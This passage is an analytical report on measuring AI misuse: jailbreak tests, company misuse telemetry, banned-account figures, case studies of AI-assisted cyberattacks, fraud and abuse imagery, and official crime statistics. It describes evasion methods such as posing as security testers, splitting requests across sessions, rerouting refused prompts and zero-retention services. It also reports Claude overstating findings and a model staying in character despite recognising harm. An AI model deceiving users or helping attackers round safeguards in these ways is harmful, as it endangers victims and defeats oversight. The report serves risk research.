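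Testers working privately with Anthropic found jailbreaks, and fixing them took longer than the company had hoped. Anthropic said that, in limited testing, most of these jailbreaks appeared to make the model's answers worse. But the strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covers, barely reduced the model's accuracy. This result weakens any argument that relies on jailbreaks degrading the answers, although it does not show that the jailbreak was public.

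The verdict also accounts for ways to get harmful help that a jailbreak test would miss. Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company and a few hundred people elsewhere. An attacker might get an exemption by deception or steal an exempt customer's access key. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it vets these customers and watches for leaked keys, but it expects to grant more exemptions over time. A complete estimate of *q*, the chance of getting past the safeguards, would include these routes.

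A verdict in words can reflect evidence that nobody knows how to quantify, and it avoids the false precision of multiplying several guesses. But "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another, a difference larger than most of the effects in the numerical models. Anthropic chose the wording and the evidence, and removed some details from the published version for safety reasons. Outsiders can dispute its reasoning but can't calculate how much the verdict should change if, for example, jailbreaks were available twice as often. The report predates Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so its conclusion does not cover the company's strongest current models.

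## Reading the misuse figures that AI companies disclose

AI companies have evidence that outside risk modellers lack, because some of the people who want to cause harm use the companies' own models for part of the work. Companies learn about this misuse from logs, classifiers, investigations and account bans. This information, called misuse telemetry, could in principle replace some of the guesses in a risk model, especially about how many people attempt harm and how long they persist. The published figures are rarely good enough for this, because most count what a company found and chose to disclose, and readers can't tell how much it missed.

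### From a flag to a published case

Telemetry usually begins when a classifier flags a message or someone complains. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports. Investigators then examine some flagged accounts, work out what each person was doing, and may ban the account and any others they can link to it. The company may later describe a few cases publicly.

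Some misuse goes uncounted at every stage. A classifier flags only what its developers built it to recognize, and people can evade it by spreading out their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes weapons developers who split their requests across many sessions so that no single session revealed their purpose. Investigators can also misread what they see, because a request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from a criminal or from a consultant the network's owner hired.

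After a ban, the company can no longer observe activity on the account, but the ban doesn't always stop the person behind it. In one of the September cases, an operator regained access within days of a ban and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Banning those accounts too would raise the number of bans without adding a new offender.

Companies also decide which cases to publish and which to refer to the authorities. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which compares the policies of six US companies, notes that US law permits but does not require emergency disclosure. The number of referrals therefore depends on company policy as well as on what users do.

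*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of AI agent failures, has a similar limitation. Its counts "track who publishes", because companies with established disclosure programs are more visible and few people report safeguards that worked. A company that publishes twenty cases of misuse may have a worse problem than one that publishes none, or it may have searched for misuse more thoroughly.

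### What a misuse rate would need

To estimate how much misuse takes place, a company would have to correct its flags for two kinds of error:

*real misuse = flags × share of flags that are correct / share of real misuse that gets flagged*

Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts and 20% of the flags are correct, so it has found 2,000 real cases. The true number is 4,000 if its classifiers catch half of all misuse, and 40,000 if they catch one case in twenty. To convert either number into a rate, readers also need the total number of users.

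Investigators can estimate the share of correct flags by reading flagged accounts. The share of misuse that gets flagged is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of the cases that went unnoticed. Reading a random sample of all accounts would help with common kinds of misuse but not with rare ones. If one account in 100,000 belonged to someone planning serious harm, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of including even one such account. A company can also have testers pose as attackers and record how many it catches, but this covers only the methods the testers think of.

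Companies usually publish none of these quantities, but Anthropic regularly publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of such disclosures, gives a figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

The number of banned accounts fell by more than a third and then doubled, but misuse may not have changed by the same amounts. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from countries it does not serve, and one organization can be responsible for thousands of bans. The September report describes a Chinese AI developer that used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a single pool to collect Claude's answers as training data.

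Appeals give little indication of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, or about 3%. But the appeals amounted to less than 4% of the bans, and the people who appealed were probably not typical of banned users. Someone with many throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead.

Anthropic also reports on child sexual abuse material every six months. It checks material that users upload to services it runs itself, using classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Any count it reports would therefore be closer to the number of detected uploads than to the amount of material a model helped someone create, and it could rise because the classifiers improved or more people used the services.

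### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe one kind of misuse in more detail. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about the activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' objectives and techniques that Murray and colleagues also used, so the sample is not random.

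For each account, Anthropic wrote a summary of what the person had done, and the researchers extracted the techniques mentioned in it. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 objectives in the catalogue. The table gives some of the main results.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection (any technique) | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
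| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The 6.5% figure represents 54 accounts. It does not measure the share of attackers who get into a network or the chance that an attack succeeds. A person might write malware with Claude and then carry out the intrusion by hand or with another model, and Anthropic would see only the malware writing. Safeguards may also have stopped some requests for help with later stages.

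The requirement for detail probably affects the results too. Someone who works with a model for weeks leaves far more to analyse than someone who gives up after a refusal, so the sample may lean towards persistent users. Four fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which may show what attackers prefer or may partly reflect how much evidence a programming session leaves. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, more than 2,000 for every account in the study.

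### A score that adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they were seeking, and the actual or potential impact, whereas a conventional risk equation multiplies these components.

They chose addition because multiplying would hide cases they want investigators to notice. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working attack tool, which multiplication would score as zero for lack of intent. In another, a criminal has built malware but has no known victim, so the score would be zero for lack of impact.

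This makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but the scores can't be used in the four-factor product for expected harm. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 60 also doesn't mean twice as much expected harm as a score of 30, because an account can score well above zero when the chance of any harm is very small.

The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this difference may come from the scoring itself, since using a model inside a victim's network is likely to count as both a larger contribution and a larger impact. The number of techniques mattered less. A cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used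 at least as many. The campaign stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself, which MITRE ATT&CK has no category for.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI-assisted attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

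Better detection could produce the whole rise. In the invented example below, the same number of people misuse a model in the same ways in both periods. The only change is that the company gets better at catching the higher-risk users.

| Invented figures | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers | 500 | 500 |
| Lower-risk attackers caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
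| Higher-risk attackers caught | 100 (20%) | 255 (51%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed as well. Between the two halves, Guru and colleagues found 8.9% more use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's systems and 6.2% more use for automated data theft, while use for developing tools fell by 12%. These changes fit their view that attackers now rely on models more during live intrusions. But a classifier that had become better at recognizing live intrusions would produce the same pattern.

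The researchers also write that the number of people using AI for such operations is growing, but a change in the make-up of a selected sample can't establish that. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to find the highest-risk users, partly because of this study, so a repeat might find a higher share even if nobody's behaviour had changed. SecurityBrief reports that Google also feeds its observations of misuse back into its safety systems. To compare misuse figures from one year to the next, readers need to know how detection changed in between.

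### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report has sections on seven kinds of harm: computer attacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

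The number of cases in each section therefore does not show how common each harm is. Of the six weapons cases, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, but this does not mean that half of all such misuse comes from China. Selected cases are better suited to showing that something is possible, since one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that nobody uses a model for a certain purpose.

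Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. These are sensible criteria, but an investigation, unlike a controlled trial, has no comparison group. The investigators see only what people did with Claude and have to imagine how the same people would have managed without it.

Anthropic also sees little of what happens outside its service. The group in Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons and test-fired a rocket. Anthropic believes the test failed, because the group came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. If the test had succeeded, the group might have had no reason to mention it to Claude.

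Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's strong safeguards on these models may be part of the reason. But Mythos models were available only to selected partners, and Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months. Readers would need a rate of misuse per user or per month to tell how much the safeguards contributed.

### The biological cases

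The section on biological misuse describes five cases of scientists whose work could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The cases are fairly good evidence that some researchers with ties to state programs want to use American models and will go to some trouble to do so, which jailbreak tests cannot show. These researchers reached Claude through servers in the United States, resellers and accounts with randomly generated email addresses.

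The companies' disclosures also show what some people do when a model refuses. One platform served dozens of life scientists, including some with military associations. Its developer built it to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would probably refuse them. This is direct evidence of displacement, which modellers otherwise have to infer from the behaviour of criminal gangs. In another case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a researcher's requests to its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest models instead. Anthropic judged that these provided mostly clerical help.

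Anthropic could not tell from the logs what the work was for. Research into what makes a disease dangerous can help people develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist may not know which one their employer intends. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Nothing in the five cases shows that anyone was harmed. Anthropic itself judged that one researcher received only limited help from Claude, and nobody measured how the research would have gone without it.

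In three of the cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through, as intended. Anthropic designed them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and this was expert work with legitimate uses. A count of classifier flags would have missed most of it.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Because the search covered a defined period, it is closer to a systematic count than the five selected cases. It still includes only users whom Anthropic could connect to such institutions, and the company doesn't say exactly how many efforts were of concern. The result also has little bearing on lone novices, who may have very different aims and need much more help.

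Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers regularly get around its controls, not that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. The cases could inform a risk model's assumptions about who seeks help and where they go after a refusal, but they provide no estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it would do.

### What Google sees

Google has different evidence about misuse because it also investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on the group's own research, the use of Google's Gemini models, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organizations respond to intrusions. CyberInsider describes a similar mix of sources for the September edition.

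An investigation that starts with the victim can uncover the use of any company's model, including one that the attacker ran privately. But Mandiant sees only intrusions that somebody noticed and asked it to investigate, so failed attempts are probably under-represented. A company that examines its own users' accounts can see failed attempts, but it often can't tell them from successful ones.

In September, according to CyberInsider, Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit previously unknown flaws from start to finish against real targets, but it had seen agents run established tools with much less human involvement. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next edition "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

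The two findings are compatible. The November announcement described attackers who use models to study software updates, work out which flaw each update repaired, and build an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The software's maker already knows about those flaws. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that the attacks used no groundbreaking methods but were much faster and larger in scale.

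Google's "Stage 5" threat level means that AI carried out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, although the announcement's headline describes this work as happening without human involvement. The level appears to record the most advanced behaviour seen so far, so a handful of cases could raise it. It does not measure how many attacks involve AI or how much damage AI adds.

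ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark Hultquist made in September. Even if he is right, we can't infer from his remark how much harm AI adds, because a gang that uses AI to translate its emails would count the same as one that uses it to break into networks. Google also sells security services, so it stands to gain when customers worry about such attacks.

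### What OpenAI sees

In its reports on influence operations, OpenAI tries to trace their effects beyond the chatbot. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The first appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI published its findings.

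OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a 1 means a campaign stayed within one community or platform, while a 6 means it led to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, the highest rating it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and the same operators' social media comments a 2.

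The rating describes the whole campaign, not ChatGPT's part in it. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and also to forge some documents. Local employees, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, did much of the published research themselves. OpenAI said both campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI and used AI to make some of the work easier. A campaign could therefore score a 5 even if AI added very little to its reach.

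The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusual amount of information about the campaign, but not all of it was reliable. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against accepting their claims. The amount of text a model produces is also a poor guide to influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one batch of AI-written social media posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. In another case, OpenAI could rate the public part of an operation but had too little evidence to assess the covert part.

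The number of accounts can be just as misleading. In February 2026, CyberScoop reported on an operation against Chinese critics in which OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account. Documents uploaded to that account described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media profiles and the use of Chinese AI models. ChatGPT refused to help with one campaign, but weeks later the user returned with prompts indicating that it had gone ahead. A tally of misuse would count this operation as one account and one successful refusal.

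By October, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. This rate covers only the operations it exposed, and the total number is unknown.

### Whether outsiders can check

The main objection to all these reports is that outsiders can't verify them. The companies hold the logs, choose the cases, assess the harm and have a stake in the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI might want to appear vigilant, or to play down how useful their models were to criminals. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on a Chinese campaign against American data centres while it was trying to raise money to build data centres itself. CyberScoop remarked that OpenAI "is not a neutral party".

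The companies often report findings that make their stories less dramatic. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign against data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Anthropic published cases in which its classifiers let questionable work through and a banned operator quickly returned. Such disclosures make outright exaggeration less likely, but a company could be candid about every case it publishes and still leave out the most embarrassing ones.

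Another reply is that outsiders can check some of the details. Anthropic published web addresses and other technical traces from several operations, and Microsoft separately described the method of theft used in one of them. After OpenAI's October report, NPR identified some of the outlets that carried the Iranian articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerned a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website claimed UNICEF as a partner, but a follow-up from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reported that UNICEF denied this. The website was still publishing after OpenAI banned the accounts.

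These checks are useful evidence that the operations were real. They can't confirm what a model contributed, because only the private conversations record that, or reveal which cases a company left out. An independent auditor could address both problems by examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts, though this would expose many innocent users' conversations to someone outside the company.

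### Use that leaves no record

Even an honest company can report only the misuse it can detect. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. A classifier can still block a message as it arrives, but investigators can't later look for a pattern across weeks of work. The platform for life scientists used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its customers continued to reach Claude through that service after Anthropic had banned the associated accounts. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering its models safely in advanced biology.

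Resellers also make the figures harder to interpret by putting many people behind one account. In one biological case, a single account relayed tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom was responsible for the research that concerned Anthropic. Google reported in February 2026 that some underground services advertise their own AI models but run on jailbroken commercial ones. The commercial provider might see a single heavy user where there are hundreds of buyers. Stolen access keys cause a similar problem, since the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

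Developers receive no data from open-weight models running on a user's own hardware, so evidence of misuse has to come from elsewhere, such as a victim's computers or an attacker's mistakes. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group that broke into American medical facilities ran its own model on hijacked cloud servers. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's September report used a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only the work that involved Claude.

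## Tracing documented harm back to a model

Misuse telemetry starts with an account and follows its user for as long as the company can see. Victims, police and charities start from the other end, with lost savings, a leaked database or an abuse image. To find out whether a jailbreak contributed to such harm, an investigator has to answer four questions:

1. Did somebody suffer harm, or did an attacker only prepare or attempt it?
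2. Did the attacker use an AI model?
3. Did the attacker get past a safeguard, or did the model give help that it would give anyone?
4. Would the harm have happened without the model?

The table applies these questions to nine incidents. Nobody can rerun an incident without the model, so the last column contains judgements rather than findings.

| Incident | Harm? | Model used? | Safeguard bypassed? | Would it have happened anyway? |
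|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | Yes; ransoms paid unknown | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Yes, a handful of intrusions | Yes | Yes, by deception | Probably in part |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Yes, stolen email and records | Yes | Unknown | Probably in part |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Yes, stolen data and extortion | Yes | Unknown | Probably in part |
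| Attacks on European political groups, 2026 | Yes, exposed personal data | Yes | Unknown | Doubtful on this scale |
| Dating-app network, 2026 | Yes; money lost unknown | Yes | No refusal to overcome | Possibly, with far more staff |
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Yes, injuries | Yes | Apparently not | Probably |
| Sexualized Grok images, early 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | In part |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Yes, about $6.3 billion | Yes, the victim's own tool | Unclear | Unknown |

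### Break-ins with a model's help

The November 2025 case is the clearest example of a bypassed safeguard. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators told Claude they were employees of security firms running defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

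Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a cyberattack. Outside researchers quoted by Ars Technica doubted that the attack was so autonomous. Other investigators can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic's account names no victims and lists no technical traces to search for. Claude's share of the useful work may also have been smaller. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings, reported login details that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

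The group relied mainly on freely available hacking tools, and a state-backed team presumably had people who could run them. Claude probably let the group attack more targets at once with fewer people. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and the human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The work needed little human attention, but these figures don't show how long a skilled person would have taken with the same tools.

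Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic later added that people closely directed the operation and that the intrusions began with compromised remote-access connections. Claude may therefore have helped more after the break-ins than with the break-ins themselves. Estimating the losses would require knowing which victims paid and what the others spent on recovery, since the amounts demanded don't measure loss.

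Anthropic's September 2026 report documents more extensive thefts. One Russian operation, which public reporting links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, took email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The number of records is a poor measure of the harm, because some of the people in them may suffer identity fraud years from now and others may never notice anything.

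Other cases in the report involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it. They took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment-card records from one technology provider, then posted them on a public website to press the company to pay. They also extracted data belonging to about 200 business customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

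The evidence for some of the other damage is weaker. The attackers reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but they may not have copied them all. Anthropic also reports the attackers' claim that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but does not confirm it.

In both the Russian and the ShinyHunters cases, the safeguards failed to stop Claude from doing work that Anthropic prohibits. Anthropic does not say whether the attackers had to deceive the model, or whether the model and the classifiers did not recognize the requests as part of an attack. A jailbreak test would reveal little about harmful work that the safeguards never recognized.

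Both groups were already known for this kind of attack. Anthropic writes that none of the computer attacks in its report depended on an entirely new technique and that AI mainly changed their cost and speed. Investigators can count the thefts in which the groups used Claude, but they cannot directly observe how many would have happened without it.

The case that a model added harm is stronger when the attacker has few resources. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included student applications from minors and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The activist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people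 linked to a political movement.

Anthropic believes one person built the whole platform. A skilled programmer could have made something similar before AI, but probably not while also attacking dozens of organizations. The people listed may face harassment for their politics, and Anthropic can't retrieve their data with a ban.

### Harm from ordinary requests

According to Anthropic, a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Claude to play most of the people on them. The studio didn't need to break into anything to do this. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

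Anthropic does not report how much users spent in total. More than money was at stake, because some users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its reply stayed in character.

The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversations themselves showed neither the deception nor the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the sampled exchanges. A tester could record this as an attack success rate of nearly 100%, but the same instructions would be harmless in an app whose users knew they were talking to a machine.

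The spies in the November case also lied about their purpose, so there is no sharp line between a jailbreak and an ordinary request. They had to lie because Claude would otherwise have refused to attack a network, whereas the dating studio asked for something Claude normally provides and left out what it was for.

The studio might have managed without Claude, but at a much higher cost. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages. At 60 messages an hour, writing them by hand would take more than 39,000 hours, or about 490 full-time employees working for two weeks. Scam centres in South-East Asia already employ hundreds of thousands of people, so hiring that many is possible. The studio could also have replaced Claude with another company's model, since it already used such models to suggest replies and create pictures.

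In the Las Vegas case, a US soldier died and seven other people suffered minor injuries when a truck exploded outside a hotel on January 1, 2025. Police said the soldier had used ChatGPT while preparing. Each of the reported questions looked harmless on its own, and OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. If these accounts are right, the soldier did not have to get around a refusal, and a search engine would probably have worked as well. ChatGPT could still have saved time or made the plan seem more manageable, but nobody can now find out whether it did.

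In early 2026, people used Grok, the model built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Many simply asked for the change. Such an image violates the person in it as soon as someone shares it, so almost no steps separate the model's output from the harm. Other tools could already do this, and some of the images would have appeared anyway. But Grok let people alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result without leaving X, which probably increased the number of victims considerably.

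In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after hijacking one of its own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in *The Jerusalem Post* in November, argued that only the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Even if that is right, the theft might have failed without the tool. Testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful questions does little to show how easily an outsider could turn a company's own AI against it.

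### What openly harmful requests leave out

The dating apps, the Las Vegas explosion and most of the Grok images apparently required no jailbreak. For the Russian, ShinyHunters and European political cases, the public record does not show whether the attackers needed one. These nine incidents show that serious harm can occur without a jailbreak, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of all AI-assisted harm involves one.

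Most jailbreak tests use requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. The results of such a test would have been misleading in a case Anthropic describes. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks that looked like ordinary web development. The operator ended up with spying software and fake login pages. Anthropic saw the operator use Claude to build and test these tools, but not to attack anyone with them.

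A risk modeller who set *q*, the chance of getting past the safeguards, at one in ten for this operator would have been far too low. A better estimate would combine two kinds of request:

*q = share asking openly × success rate when asking openly + share asking indirectly × success rate when asking indirectly*

Suppose 10% of attackers ask openly and succeed 10% of the time, while 90% ask indirectly and succeed 80% of the time. Overall, 73% get help. If the developer halves the success rate for open requests, the overall figure falls only to 72.5%, although a benchmark made up of open requests would show a drop from 10% to 5%.

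Refusing openly harmful requests still matters because some attackers lack the skill to ask indirectly. A novice who wants step-by-step help with a weapon, for example, may find it hard to ask without revealing the purpose.

Blocking more indirect requests also blocks ordinary users who make the same ones. In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, the system could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Many of the programming tasks would be acceptable in another product. To stop such projects without refusing ordinary programmers, a provider has to look at the whole project and who is behind it. A test of single answers does not measure how well a provider does this.

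### What the FBI counts as AI-related

A handful of incidents isn't enough to estimate harm per year, so a risk modeller might turn to official totals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses.

The FBI classifies a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This can lead to both undercounting and overcounting. A victim who never learns that a chatbot wrote the scammer's messages has no reason to mention AI. Someone who lost money to a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI might mention it even if the fraudsters used none.

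Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, while losses from all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. The FBI takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realize how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The averages below come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints.

| 2025 complaints | Number | Losses | Average loss |
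|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| All cyber-enabled fraud | 452,868 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| AI-related investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |

The average AI-related loss is nearly twice the average for all complaints, but about the same as the average for online fraud. Among investment fraud complaints, the average loss is 22% higher when the complaint mentions AI. AI may make these scams more effective, or fraudsters may use it on richer targets. People who lose more may also write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

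Older people bear much of the loss. Complainants aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses, an average of about $112,000 each. A retired person may be unable to earn back a loss of that size.

Much of the AI that the FBI includes in these complaints is something other than a chatbot, such as software that clones voices or fakes videos of celebrities. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble. A fraudster may not need a jailbreak to clone a voice, because voice cloning has many legitimate uses and the software may be unable to distinguish them from fraud.

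The total also captures very little of the harm from break-ins. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their reported losses were zero. The FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business and the cost of repairs, and some victims report no amount. A robbed company usually can't see which model the attacker used, so the ShinyHunters thefts could be missing from the AI-related total even if every victim filed a complaint.

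The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, less than its overall totals, so the figures for individual crimes may be too low.

Even a perfect count of losses involving AI would not measure the losses AI added, because fraudsters might have taken some of the money without it. If they would have taken 80% of the $893 million anyway, AI added about $179 million, but if they would have taken only 20%, it added about $714 million. The complaints don't show which percentage is closer, or how many fraudsters used a jailbreak.

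### Counting abuse imagery made with AI

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the images IWF assessed in 2025 were AI-generated and showed realistic abuse, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also counts 3,443 videos, for a total of 8,029 items, and its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this total rose 14%. The 154% rise in The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is in the number of reports that contained such imagery, not the number of images and videos.

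| Realistic AI-generated abuse imagery | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The two approximate figures for 2024 follow from the 14% rise and the number of videos. Data from the same year can therefore support a headline about a huge increase, a modest increase or a fall. One report can contain many images, and a video counts the same as an image.

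Images have since become more common again. The IWF (2026) found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the 4,586 in the IWF's own annual data, but the difference is much smaller than the rise.

The IWF's definition covers imagery made entirely or partly with generative AI. An AI-generated image counts as realistic under British law only if it is indistinguishable from a photograph, and the IWF records cartoon-like material separately. Analysts are most likely to mistake the most convincing fakes for photographs, and the IWF says they often identify an image as synthetic only because they recognize the victim. The true number of AI-generated images could therefore be higher than the IWF's count.

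The number of images does not show how many children were harmed, because one child may appear in many of them. The victims are often real children. The IWF reports that offenders use images of abused children to train models and create new images of known victims. New abuse images of a survivor may therefore keep appearing years after the original crime. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in 2025.

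Children also report such images themselves, through a service called Report Remove. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 were of sexual images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been edited without AI. The headline of IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* attributes the images to AI, but the summary describes them as "suspected AI, or otherwise manipulated" imagery.

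None of these figures shows which model was used or whether its developer had tried to prevent such use. Someone using a model without safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak. Investigators also can't tell from an image whether, without the model, its maker would have edited a photograph by hand, shared existing material or done nothing. If a child's likeness appears only because AI made it easy, the model added all of the harm to that child, but if someone would have faked the image anyway, the model may have made it more realistic or led to more images.

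### What incident databases record

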